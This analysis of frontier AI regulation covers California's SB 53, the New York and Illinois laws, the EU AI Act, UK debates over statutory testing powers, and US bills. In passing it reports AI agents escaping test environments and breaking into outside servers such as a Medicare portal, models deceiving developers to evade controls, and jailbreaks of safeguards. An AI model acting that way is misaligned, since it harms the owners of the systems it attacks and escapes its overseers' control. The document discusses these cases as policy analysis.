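The most important change under SB 53 is that a company can break the law by ignoring its own framework. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had done this when it released a coding model, GPT-5.3-Codex, without safeguards that its framework called for. OpenAI denied breaking the law and said the wording of its framework was ambiguous. This dispute differs from one over a voluntary commitment because a state attorney general had the power to take it to court. But there is no public record of the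 attorney general doing so, or of any penalty under SB 53.

A legal duty to keep their promises gives companies a reason to promise less and to word their promises vaguely. The separate compliance framework that Nathan Calvin criticised Anthropic for writing is an example of promising less. SB 53 does little to prevent this, since it lists subjects that a framework must cover but sets no level of safety that a model must reach. The maximum penalty is also small for a company with billions of dollars in revenue, although a lawsuit from its home state would be embarrassing.

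The duty to report incidents has been even less useful so far. SB 53 defines four kinds of "critical safety incident":

- someone gains access to a model's weights or steals them, and this leads to death or injury
- a catastrophic risk becomes real and causes harm
- a developer loses control of a model, and this leads to death or injury
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk

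An agent that breaks into another company's server without hurting anyone does not clearly fit any of these. Fischer and Presta found that no escape so far had clearly met the standard in California's law or the nearly identical one in New York and Illinois. Pho (2026) reports in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* that Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 53, thought the narrower scope was a mistake. When companies file reports, the public will see only an annual summary without names, which the state must produce from 2027.

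Employees could fill some of the gaps, because SB 53 protects whistleblowers. But late amendments narrowed the protection mainly to staff whose job is to assess or manage the most serious risks, so an ordinary engineer who notices something alarming may not qualify. Winshell (2025) criticized this narrowing in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*.

SB 53 is weak partly because Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a stronger bill, SB 1047, in 2024. That bill would have required safety tests, annual outside audits and the ability to shut a model down promptly. SB 53 replaced it a year later and lost some of its own provisions after technology companies lobbied against them, as Winshell describes in *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (2025).

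After the escapes of 2026, Newsom returned to some of the ideas in the vetoed bill. On 18 September he told state agencies to develop new AI safety plans, according to CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026). *California State Politics AI Safety Overview* (Moses, 2026) lists the options they had to consider, including compulsory independent checks, auditors inside companies, "kill switches" and wider incident reporting. The agencies had to give Newsom recommendations by 16 November. For now, another California law lets developers hire state-approved auditors, but nothing requires them to.

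### New York and the threat of federal override

New York's legislature passed a version of the RAISE Act in 2025 that would have prohibited developers from deploying a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill that December after negotiating changes that removed the prohibition and brought the text close to California's law. The signed act sets a shorter deadline for reporting incidents than California's and creates an oversight office in the state's financial regulator. Illinois has passed a similar law, SB 315, which also starts in 2027. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* describes all three laws as focused on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting.

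So it is too early to know how companies will behave under the New York and Illinois laws. These laws might add little, because a developer can use much the same documents in all three states. But they make the duties harder to escape, since a lobbyist who weakened one state's law would still have to deal with the other two.

The federal government is a bigger threat to these laws. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to drop a proposed ten-year freeze on state AI laws from a budget bill. That December, Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. Moses lists California's laws among the task force's targets. An executive order cannot repeal a state law, so SB 53 stays in force unless a court strikes it down or Congress overrides it. It was still in force in mid-November 2026.

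The threat may still affect what states attempt. Moses expects any binding safety standard in California to meet federal resistance. Legislators who want a law to survive have a reason to stick to disclosure requirements, which are easier to defend than a power to block a product people use nationwide.

OpenAI called for binding national rules in September, reversing its earlier position, according to Euronews' *OpenAI makes U-turn and calls for binding national AI safety rules* (2026). Depending on their text, national rules could be stronger than the state laws or replace them with something weaker.

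### Have the laws changed what companies do?

The laws have done somewhat better than voluntary promises on disclosure. When Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in 2025 without a model card, it could argue that the Seoul text set no deadline for one. A large developer that did the same under SB 53 would risk a penalty. *OpenAI aligns safety practices with EU AI Act's GPAI Code* (Daws, 2026) reports that, just before enforcement began, OpenAI set out how its practices matched the EU code. But companies had published similar material before these laws, so it is hard to know how much of it is new.

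The Hugging Face report is weaker evidence than it first appears, because OpenAI also told the public about the attack and might have disclosed it to both the public and the AI Office without a law. A report about an incident that a company wanted to keep quiet would be much better evidence. The RubyGems incident could have provided such a report, but OpenAI did not file one.

On 16 September OpenAI disclosed further cases of agents misbehaving and announced an internal framework for reporting incidents faster. The Commission had warned developers earlier that month to take incident reporting seriously. But OpenAI was also dealing with the Medicare breach, the researchers who had exposed RubyGems and public criticism from AI companies' employees. The AI Act may have contributed to these steps, but it is unclear how much.

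No frontier developer has publicly attributed a delay to the AI Act or SB 53. The American export order took Fable 5 off the market within hours, although its legal basis was much weaker than that of the AI Office's power to seek a recall. The White House also got OpenAI to stagger the release of GPT-5.6 without a formal order. Governments evidently need both legal powers and officials who are prepared to act, and the Commission usually moves slowly.

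The EU's powers were only four months old in early December 2026, and competition or data protection cases in Brussels often take years, so it would be unfair to judge the EU harshly yet. Companies may also have become more careful before August to avoid being the first fined. Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute, an AI safety group, called one set of the Commission's early information requests "a necessary first step" but said such requests alone were not enough to enforce the Act. A formal investigation of OpenAI or Anthropic would be a better test, especially if the Commission asked for a costly change that the company did not want to make.

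### What reaches users in Britain

Some of the benefits extend to other countries. Anyone in London can read a framework that a company publishes for California, and the UK institute can use it to decide what to test. If the AI Office made a developer strengthen a model's safeguards, the developer might well release the same version everywhere, because maintaining a weaker one for Britain would take extra work.

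Rules about containment would probably do more than other rules to protect people abroad. An agent that escapes from a test can attack a computer in any country, as Australia discovered, so a developer that builds a more secure test environment to comply with EU or California law also protects British hospitals.

Confidential information is less likely to reach Britain. The developers' reports go to the AI Office or to California's emergency officials, and no law entitles British ministers to copies. The power to restrict or recall a model covers only the EU market, so a company could withdraw a dangerous model there and continue to sell it in Britain. Blocking users by country is also much easier than checking their nationality, and the difficulty of checking nationality led Anthropic to shut down Fable 5 worldwide in June.

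The European law might have helped regulators gain access to Claude Mythos 5.1, which Anthropic withheld from British testers in September. The AI Act regulates models, and Fable 5.1 is the same underlying model with stricter safeguards. If Anthropic sold Fable 5.1 in the EU, the AI Office could argue that it had a right to evaluate the model without those safeguards. There is no public sign that the office tried, and the White House might have objected to a European test as strongly as it did to a British one.

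## The argument over giving government testers legal powers

Many British MPs, peers and researchers want officials to be able to demand access to frontier models and, in the worst cases, stop a release. Ministers reply that voluntary testing has given Britain better access than a law would, and that the country could lose access to the newest models if it acted alone. The two sides disagree mainly about how companies respond to pressure, a question researchers have studied in older industries.

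### What makes a company comply

In the simplest economic account, a company complies with a demand when refusing would cost it more. Refusing costs it the chance of a penalty multiplied by the size of the penalty, plus any goodwill it would lose with officials, customers and the public. So it complies if:

cost of complying < (chance of penalty × size of penalty) + lost goodwill

Suppose testers ask a developer to postpone a launch. The delay would cost the company $50 million, the penalty for refusing is $200 million, and refusing would cost it $10 million in goodwill.

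- If the chance of a penalty is 10%, refusing costs (0.10 × $200 million) + $10 million = $30 million. This is less than the cost of the delay, so the company refuses.
- If the chance is 25%, refusing costs (0.25 × $200 million) + $10 million = $60 million, so the company complies.

The company switches at a 20% chance. With no penalty, roughly the position in Britain, it would still agree to any request that cost it less than $10 million. That would cover fixing a software flaw in a day, but not a long delay.

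The same calculation gives a rough idea of what existing laws can do. California's maximum penalty of $1 million per violation would not change this company's decision even if the fine were certain, because refusing would still cost only $11 million. The EU could fine a company with a turnover of €10 billion up to €300 million. If we treat euros and dollars as equal, the company would accept the delay if it thought the chance of that fine was above about 13%.

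Real executives don't know the chance of a penalty, and many of them care about safety for its own sake. Their estimates of that chance can change without any new law, as they probably did after the American export order in June. A power to stop a release also works differently from a fine for refusing a test, because a company that can't legally sell its model until the testers have finished saves no time by refusing to cooperate.

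### Persuasion with sanctions behind it

High penalties also have drawbacks, since a company that expects punishment may hide problems and argue over every detail. In *Responsive Regulation* (1992), Ian Ayres, a law professor, and John Braithwaite, a criminologist, therefore argued that regulators should start with persuasion but be able to go much further.

They pictured enforcement as a pyramid. Officials settle most cases at the base, through advice and persuasion. If a company refuses to cooperate, officials move up to a formal warning, then a fine, then prosecution, and finally the suspension or revocation of its licence. If the company starts to cooperate, they move back down. Persuasion works better this way because the company knows what will follow if it refuses.

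The middle of the enforcement pyramid matters as much as the top. A regulator whose only sanction is to close a business will rarely use it over a moderate offence, and the business knows this. For frontier models, Britain has the base of a pyramid and very little above it. The American government has voluntary testing at the base and something close to a shutdown at the top. It used the latter against Anthropic, with no warning notice or modest fine available in between.

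The theory suits frontier AI in that a few companies release new models every few months, so officials can learn which of them cooperate. It suits the worst risks less well. Starting gently makes sense when a first offence does limited damage, but a company that publishes the weights of a dangerous model can't take them back after a warning.

### Chemicals and nuclear power

In 1984 a gas leak from a pesticide plant killed thousands of people in Bhopal, India. The American chemical industry's trade association responded to the loss of public trust with a programme called Responsible Care. Members promised to follow codes on pollution, accident prevention and other subjects, but the association set no explicit penalty for ignoring them.

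Andrew King and Michael Lenox examined the results in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), using 1987–1996 data from a public register in which American factories must report their releases of toxic chemicals. They weighted the chemicals by toxicity and estimated how much pollution to expect from a factory of a given size and industry. Members improved more slowly against that standard than non-members did.

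King and Lenox concluded that an industry struggles to regulate itself without explicit sanctions, because some companies join for the reputation and do little of the work. Shanti Gamper-Rabindran and Stephen Finger (2013) later estimated that joining raised a plant's pollution, weighted by toxicity, by about 16% compared with similar plants outside the programme. Both studies measured only pollution, so members may have done better on other parts of the codes, such as emergency planning.

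The American nuclear industry did better. After the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, the electricity companies set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which inspects their plants and tells their chief executives how the plants compare. Joseph Rees describes it in *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), whose title refers to the companies' fear that another accident at any plant could ruin them all. Frontier developers have a similar reason to worry about their least careful competitor.

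But the nuclear industry's institute had the backing of a government regulator, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which could shut a reactor. The institute had criticised the management of the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years with little effect. In 1987 the commission closed the plant after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. The senior executives left only after the closure, when the institute pressed the company's board for changes at the top.

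Two differences from AI probably helped the nuclear power industry regulate itself. Most electricity companies had local monopolies at the time, so they lost nothing by teaching each other to run reactors safely, whereas AI developers compete for the same customers. Engineers also knew much more about what makes a reactor safe than anyone knows about what makes a frontier model safe. These differences suggest that self-regulation will be harder for AI, but the lack of agreed standards also makes it harder to write a good law.

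### The case for British powers

The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee set out the fullest parliamentary case for new powers in its report of 18 November 2026. It argued that the government should decide which risks society accepts, because it answers to Parliament. The MPs found ten gaps in British law and policy. One is that Britain has no official definition of the harms and level of risk it will tolerate, and officials would need one to use any of the other powers fairly. The other nine gaps roughly match the five levels of government power.

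| Level | Gaps the committee found |
|---|---|
| Information | No compulsory incident reports; no requirement for evidence of safety before release; weak protection for whistleblowers |
| Access | No legal power to see a model; no independent check of companies' safety claims |
| Influence on the product | Too few controls on training, containment and use inside the company; weak safeguards for releases that nobody can reverse |
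| Power to delay or stop | No power to restrict or halt deployment |
| Power to punish | Poor rules on liability and on compensation for people harmed |

Incident reporting is the easiest of these gaps to fill. A report costs a developer little, so by the calculation above even a small penalty should be enough to secure compliance. OpenAI has already said it would accept such a duty in Australia. The law would also need to require monitoring, as the Medicare breach showed.

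Compulsory access is harder to define. eWeek's *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents* (2026) points out that a law would have to specify whether testers examine only the underlying model or also an agent with tools, passwords and an internet connection. In most of the 2026 incidents, the danger came from a model's abilities combined with what it could access, so testers entitled only to question a chatbot in a sealed environment would learn little about that danger.

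The power to stop a release is the most disputed. A written parliamentary question in January 2026 concerned what the government could do if the UK institute judged that a model posed a serious risk of helping people to build weapons of mass destruction. Narayan (2026) replied in *Artificial Intelligence* that the government believed in regulating AI at the point of use, and referred to the laws for each sector. Such laws can deal with a hospital's software, but it is hard to see which would let anyone stop the release of a general-purpose model.

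Parliament returned to the question after the release of Fable 5. According to Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence*, a peer told the House of Lords that the institute had found ways around the safeguards of Fable 5 and Mythos before their launch. The peer said that some of these methods might have let a user extract instructions for making dangerous substances, and that Anthropic released Fable 5 anyway. The peer wanted the institute to have the legal power to delay or prevent a launch in Britain. The minister confirmed that the institute had tested both models before launch.

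The peer's account is compatible with Anthropic's statement that nobody found a universal jailbreak, because a narrower weakness can still be serious. But the example shows why the power would be hard to use. The institute has found universal jailbreaks in many models that companies went on to sell without any known disaster. If one universal jailbreak were enough to stop a launch, hardly any model would have reached the market. Officials would need to decide in advance how bad a weakness must be to stop a launch, which is the committee's point about defining acceptable risk.

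The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body that studies data and AI, made a similar case in July. It praised the UK institute's technical ability but found that it was not connected to any regulator that could act on its results. According to MLex's *UK AI model testing leaves regulatory enforcement gap, says top research group* (2026), the group proposed a dedicated AI regulator that could compel access for testing, set conditions for public release and intervene when someone identifies harm. Conditions on release would provide the middle levels of Ayres and Braithwaite's pyramid. For example, an official could let a company launch a model only with stronger filters or only to a limited group of customers.

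Another argument is about fairness. In September the Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026) objected that developers have too much freedom to pass legal liability on to the organisations that use their systems, which are often smaller and less able to spot a fault. The committee wanted to make whoever is best placed to prevent the harm responsible for it. For a flaw in a frontier model, that is nearly always the developer.

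The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee added an economic argument. It cited estimates that AI could raise annual growth in British labour productivity by 0.4 to 1.3 percentage points, and argued that people will not adopt AI widely unless they trust it. The argument is plausible, but the estimates don't measure the effect of safety law on trust, so they don't show that the proposed powers would bring in more than they cost.

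### Narayan's defence of voluntary testing

Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, gave the best defence of the existing system on 8 July 2026, in evidence to what was then the Commons Business and Trade Committee. He argued that Britain should judge the system by its results. He said that, outside the United States, no country he knew of had obtained early access to models through a law, and only Britain could test unreleased closed models from Google DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI. He credited this access to "state capacity", meaning skilled staff whom companies wanted to work with, and asked why anyone would replace a method that worked.

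Charlie Maynard, a Liberal Democrat MP, said the institute had been unable to verify the final version of GPT-5.5's safeguards and had produced only interim results on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 because it had so little time with them. Narayan disputed that the institute had failed to evaluate the models and offered the committee more detail. A legal minimum testing period would fix a shortage of time but would also delay some harmless models.

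Maynard pointed out that Britain could not stop a model's release. Narayan agreed, but added that Britain could not stop the increasingly capable open models from China either, so it had to make its infrastructure and society more resilient. He is right about open models, and that is a good reason to invest in defences. But it has little bearing on closed models, which a few known companies control and can withdraw within hours.

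Narayan also called Britain's access a "very tenuous ability" and gave this as a reason to be careful about changing anything. Within two months, Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 without a British test, although British law had not changed. So his comparison with other countries was fair in July, but it did not show that the access would last. The EU's AI Office gained a legal right to evaluate models in August but has not visibly used it, so Narayan could still argue that such a right achieves little without enough expert staff.

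Some peers go further than Narayan and think companies have enough reason to cooperate without a law. In a Lords debate on 4 June, the Conservative peer Lord Young of Acton argued that Anthropic's decision to show its Mythos model to the institute proved that companies have a commercial incentive to put safety first (Parallel Parliament, 2026). He thought new rules would favour large companies that can afford compliance departments over small challengers.

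The worry about small companies applies to rules that cover the whole AI industry, but much less to a law limited to frontier models, because any company with the money to train one can also pay for some paperwork. One company's response to commercial incentives is weak evidence of how others will respond. Lord Watson of Invergowrie, a Labour peer, made this point in the same debate, saying that Anthropic had decided not to release its Mythos model to the public but that a company that cared more about profit might choose differently.

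A better argument for the voluntary system is that a law might make companies less cooperative than they are now. A company under a legal duty might have its lawyers handle requests and hand over only what the law requires. Ayres and Braithwaite wanted officials to keep sanctions in the background for this reason. The European experience is mildly reassuring, since companies still hold informal talks with the AI Office and have voluntarily given it some documents. But the AI Office has published no tests as deep as the British ones, so the comparison is incomplete.

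### Could a British law cost Britain access?

On 6 December 2026 Jonathan Reynolds, the business secretary, raised a different objection in comments to the BBC. *Government resists mandatory frontier AI testing* (Business Quarter, 2026) reports that he rejected calls for a law requiring independent tests of advanced models. He said frontier models come first from the United States and later from China, so "this is not something any one country could pass a law for". He also said that if Britain took a legal step and lost access to frontier models as a result, "that would be counterproductive" (Faisal, 2026, *UK Rejects New Law to Slow Frontier AI*). *UK cannot pass a law to make AI risks go away* (Corbett, 2026) reports that he was also responding to the idea that domestic legislation could slow the most advanced AI.

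Companies sometimes keep products out of places whose rules they dislike. In July 2024 Meta said it would withhold its next models that could process images as well as text from the EU, and blamed unpredictable regulation. Losing access to new models could be more serious for Britain now than it was for Europeans then, because banks, hospitals and government departments want the newest models to find flaws in their own software. A safety law that led a developer to withhold a model from Britain could make the country less safe if attackers abroad had that model.

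But companies that withdraw from a country can come back. In March 2023 Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' personal data, and OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in the country. It restored the service about four weeks later, after adding privacy information, a way for people to object to the use of their data in training, and an age check. Italy, which has fewer people than Britain, got some real changes in return for temporarily losing a popular product. However, the changes were easy to make, and Italy was enforcing an EU-wide law, which gave OpenAI an extra reason to settle.

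In the Lords debate in June, Lord Black of Brentwood cited the binding conduct requirements that Britain's competition regulator had imposed on Google's search business. Google then announced that it would give publishers more control over the use of their work, in Britain and elsewhere. Lord Black took this as evidence that large technology companies do not leave over proportionate rules. He had an interest in the matter, as deputy chairman of the Telegraph's owner, and Google earns far more from search in Britain than a frontier developer is likely to lose by leaving. Still, the example shows that the content of a rule matters. Reynolds's warning is persuasive against a power to delay every launch for months, but much less persuasive against a duty to report incidents or to give testers two weeks with a model.

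Britain had also just lost early access to several weeks' worth of new models without passing any law. The danger Reynolds described therefore already partly exists, and avoiding legislation does not remove it.

Other ministers have been less firmly opposed. On 23 September Narayan (2026) wrote to the committee's chair, Liam Byrne, that the government was keeping "the full range of potential interventions under consideration". Narayan's statement to Parliament on 12 October, *Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026), went further, saying that Britain could not leave it to developers alone to judge and control the dangers of their products. It announced better cyber defences and a specialist team for major incidents involving AI agents, but did not propose a right to test models.

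A week later the government tabled an amendment to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* describes its purpose as finding out how AI-related cyber incidents happen and preventing repeats, with detailed regulations and a consultation to follow. Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, reads what appears to be the same clause much more broadly, as giving the government wide discretion to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and test their systems.

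If Smith is right, ministers were seeking something close to compulsory access through a cyber security bill while Reynolds was warning against a law on testing. The two positions do not quite contradict each other, because a power to investigate after an incident is milder than a requirement to test every model before release. But a foreign company that might leave Britain over one could also leave over the other. The clause's effect will depend on regulations the government has not yet written.

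### Who should hold the powers

Supporters of new powers also disagree about who should have them. Lord Tarassenko, an engineer and independent peer, wants to make the UK institute an independent body created by law. He told the Lords in June that a future British government could otherwise repurpose or close it overnight. He had proposed a bill to protect it, but the bill was not drawn in the ballot that gives such bills time for debate. Under his proposal, the institute would test models before and after release and advise whether to ban a system in Britain, particularly one designed by other AI systems.

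The Ada Lovelace Institute would instead give the powers to a regulator. Lord Harper, a former Conservative minister, opposed any single AI regulator but supported a short law requiring existing regulators to follow common principles. Such a law would help with AI in hospitals and banks, but frontier models would still have no regulator of their own, as in 2023.

A good reason to keep testing and punishment apart is that engineers talk more freely to someone who can't fine their employer. American aviation has used this principle since 1976, when pilots and controllers began to report safety problems confidentially to NASA rather than to the regulator that could take away their licences. If the UK institute kept its advisory role and a separate regulator could order a test when a company refused one, a cooperative developer would notice little change. The separation could never be complete,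 because the institute would still have to tell the regulator about a severe danger.

### The proposals in Congress

American lawmakers don't face Reynolds's problem, since most frontier developers can't easily leave the United States. In September 2025, Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, introduced one of the stricter bills, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act. It would require developers of the most advanced systems to take part in a Department of Energy testing programme. A developer that did not take part could not legally deploy its system and would face a fine of at least $1 million for each day of violation.

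A daily fine changes the earlier calculation. If the company in the example launched anyway and sold its model for 60 days, it would owe at least $60 million, more than the $50 million it saved by not waiting, and the total would keep rising. It could not hide the violation, because a product launch is public. However, the bill requires developers to take part in the tests but not to pass them, so officials would need another power to hold back a model that did badly. The bill would also let the department demand model weights and training data, and a government store of these would be a tempting target for foreign spies.

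Anthropic has suggested a different approach in a draft bill that it had been circulating privately in Congress, which Politico published on 16 October 2026. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026), safety advocates called the draft weaker than the main frontier AI bill already before Congress.

The most important issue is the power to stop a model. Under Anthropic's draft, the government could block a model only by showing a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. After the export order in June, Anthropic had good reason to want a judge involved. A court hearing would have required officials to produce their evidence, and judging by what outside experts have said about Amazon's findings, the officials would probably have lost. Requiring a court's approval also makes it harder for a president to punish a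 company for political reasons while favouring its rival.

A requirement that the risk be "imminent" would be hard to meet before a launch, when testers may know that a model can help a novice design a pathogen but not that anyone is about to use it that way. A judge could reasonably find the risk grave but not imminent, and by the time somebody was planning an attack, a court order would come too late. Much of the evidence would also belong to the company, which would have little reason to volunteer it. Congress could partly address these problems by letting officials impose a short pause, with written reasons, and requiring court approval to extend it. American judges already issue temporary restraining orders on a similar principle, usually for no more than 14 days.

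Critics also complain that the draft would not require outside evaluators to hold a licence. A developer that chooses and pays its own evaluator may prefer a lenient one, and licensing would let the government remove evaluators that do poor work. But few organisations can test a frontier model well, and a slow licensing process could exclude some of the best of them.

The draft would also override some state laws. If it replaced California's and New York's rules with weaker ones, developers could have fewer duties than before. Anthropic accepted that this wording was "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it. The company has a legitimate interest in one national set of rules, since overlapping state deadlines add work without making models safer. But the states' rules have already been enacted, so a broad override would give up existing protections for a federal replacement that Congress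 may never pass.

### Competition between countries

Opponents of binding rules in both countries often appeal to competition. Baroness Alexander of Cleveden, a Labour peer, said in the Lords debate that the United States fears falling behind China, while Britain fears impeding growth. Lord Young said that Britain was third in the world in AI and asked how long it would stay there under heavy regulation. These opponents argue that a country that regulates alone loses business and military strength to countries that don't, and that the world ends up no safer because the same models appear anyway.

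*Racing to the Precipice* (2016), by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, supports part of this with a simple mathematical model in which several teams compete to build a powerful AI first. Each team chooses how many safety precautions to take, and precautions slow it down. The fewer precautions the winner takes, the more likely its AI is to cause a disaster. Each team therefore has a reason to take fewer precautions, particularly when there are many teams and they dislike the idea of a rival winning.

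Critics of the competition argument think rivalry is a reason to regulate. If it leads each developer to take more risk than it would like, a rule that binds them all lets each be careful without falling behind. A national law can bind every company that sells in the country, wherever it trains its models. American law covers most of the leading developers, so it could remove much of the pressure to take risks, even without China. Reynolds is right that British law could do less, which is a reason for Andy Burnham to seek common rules through the G20.

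How much a rule weakens a country's competitive position also depends on what it requires. A country could lose its lead by pausing for several months if its rivals are only months behind. A two-week test or a prompt incident report would be very unlikely to have that effect, and better protection of model weights would help preserve the lead by making the models harder to steal. Some rules would also protect countries from harm that competition does not prevent. Australia had no law that would have required OpenAI to report that its agent had broken into the Medicare portal, and the lack of one gave the country no competitive advantage.
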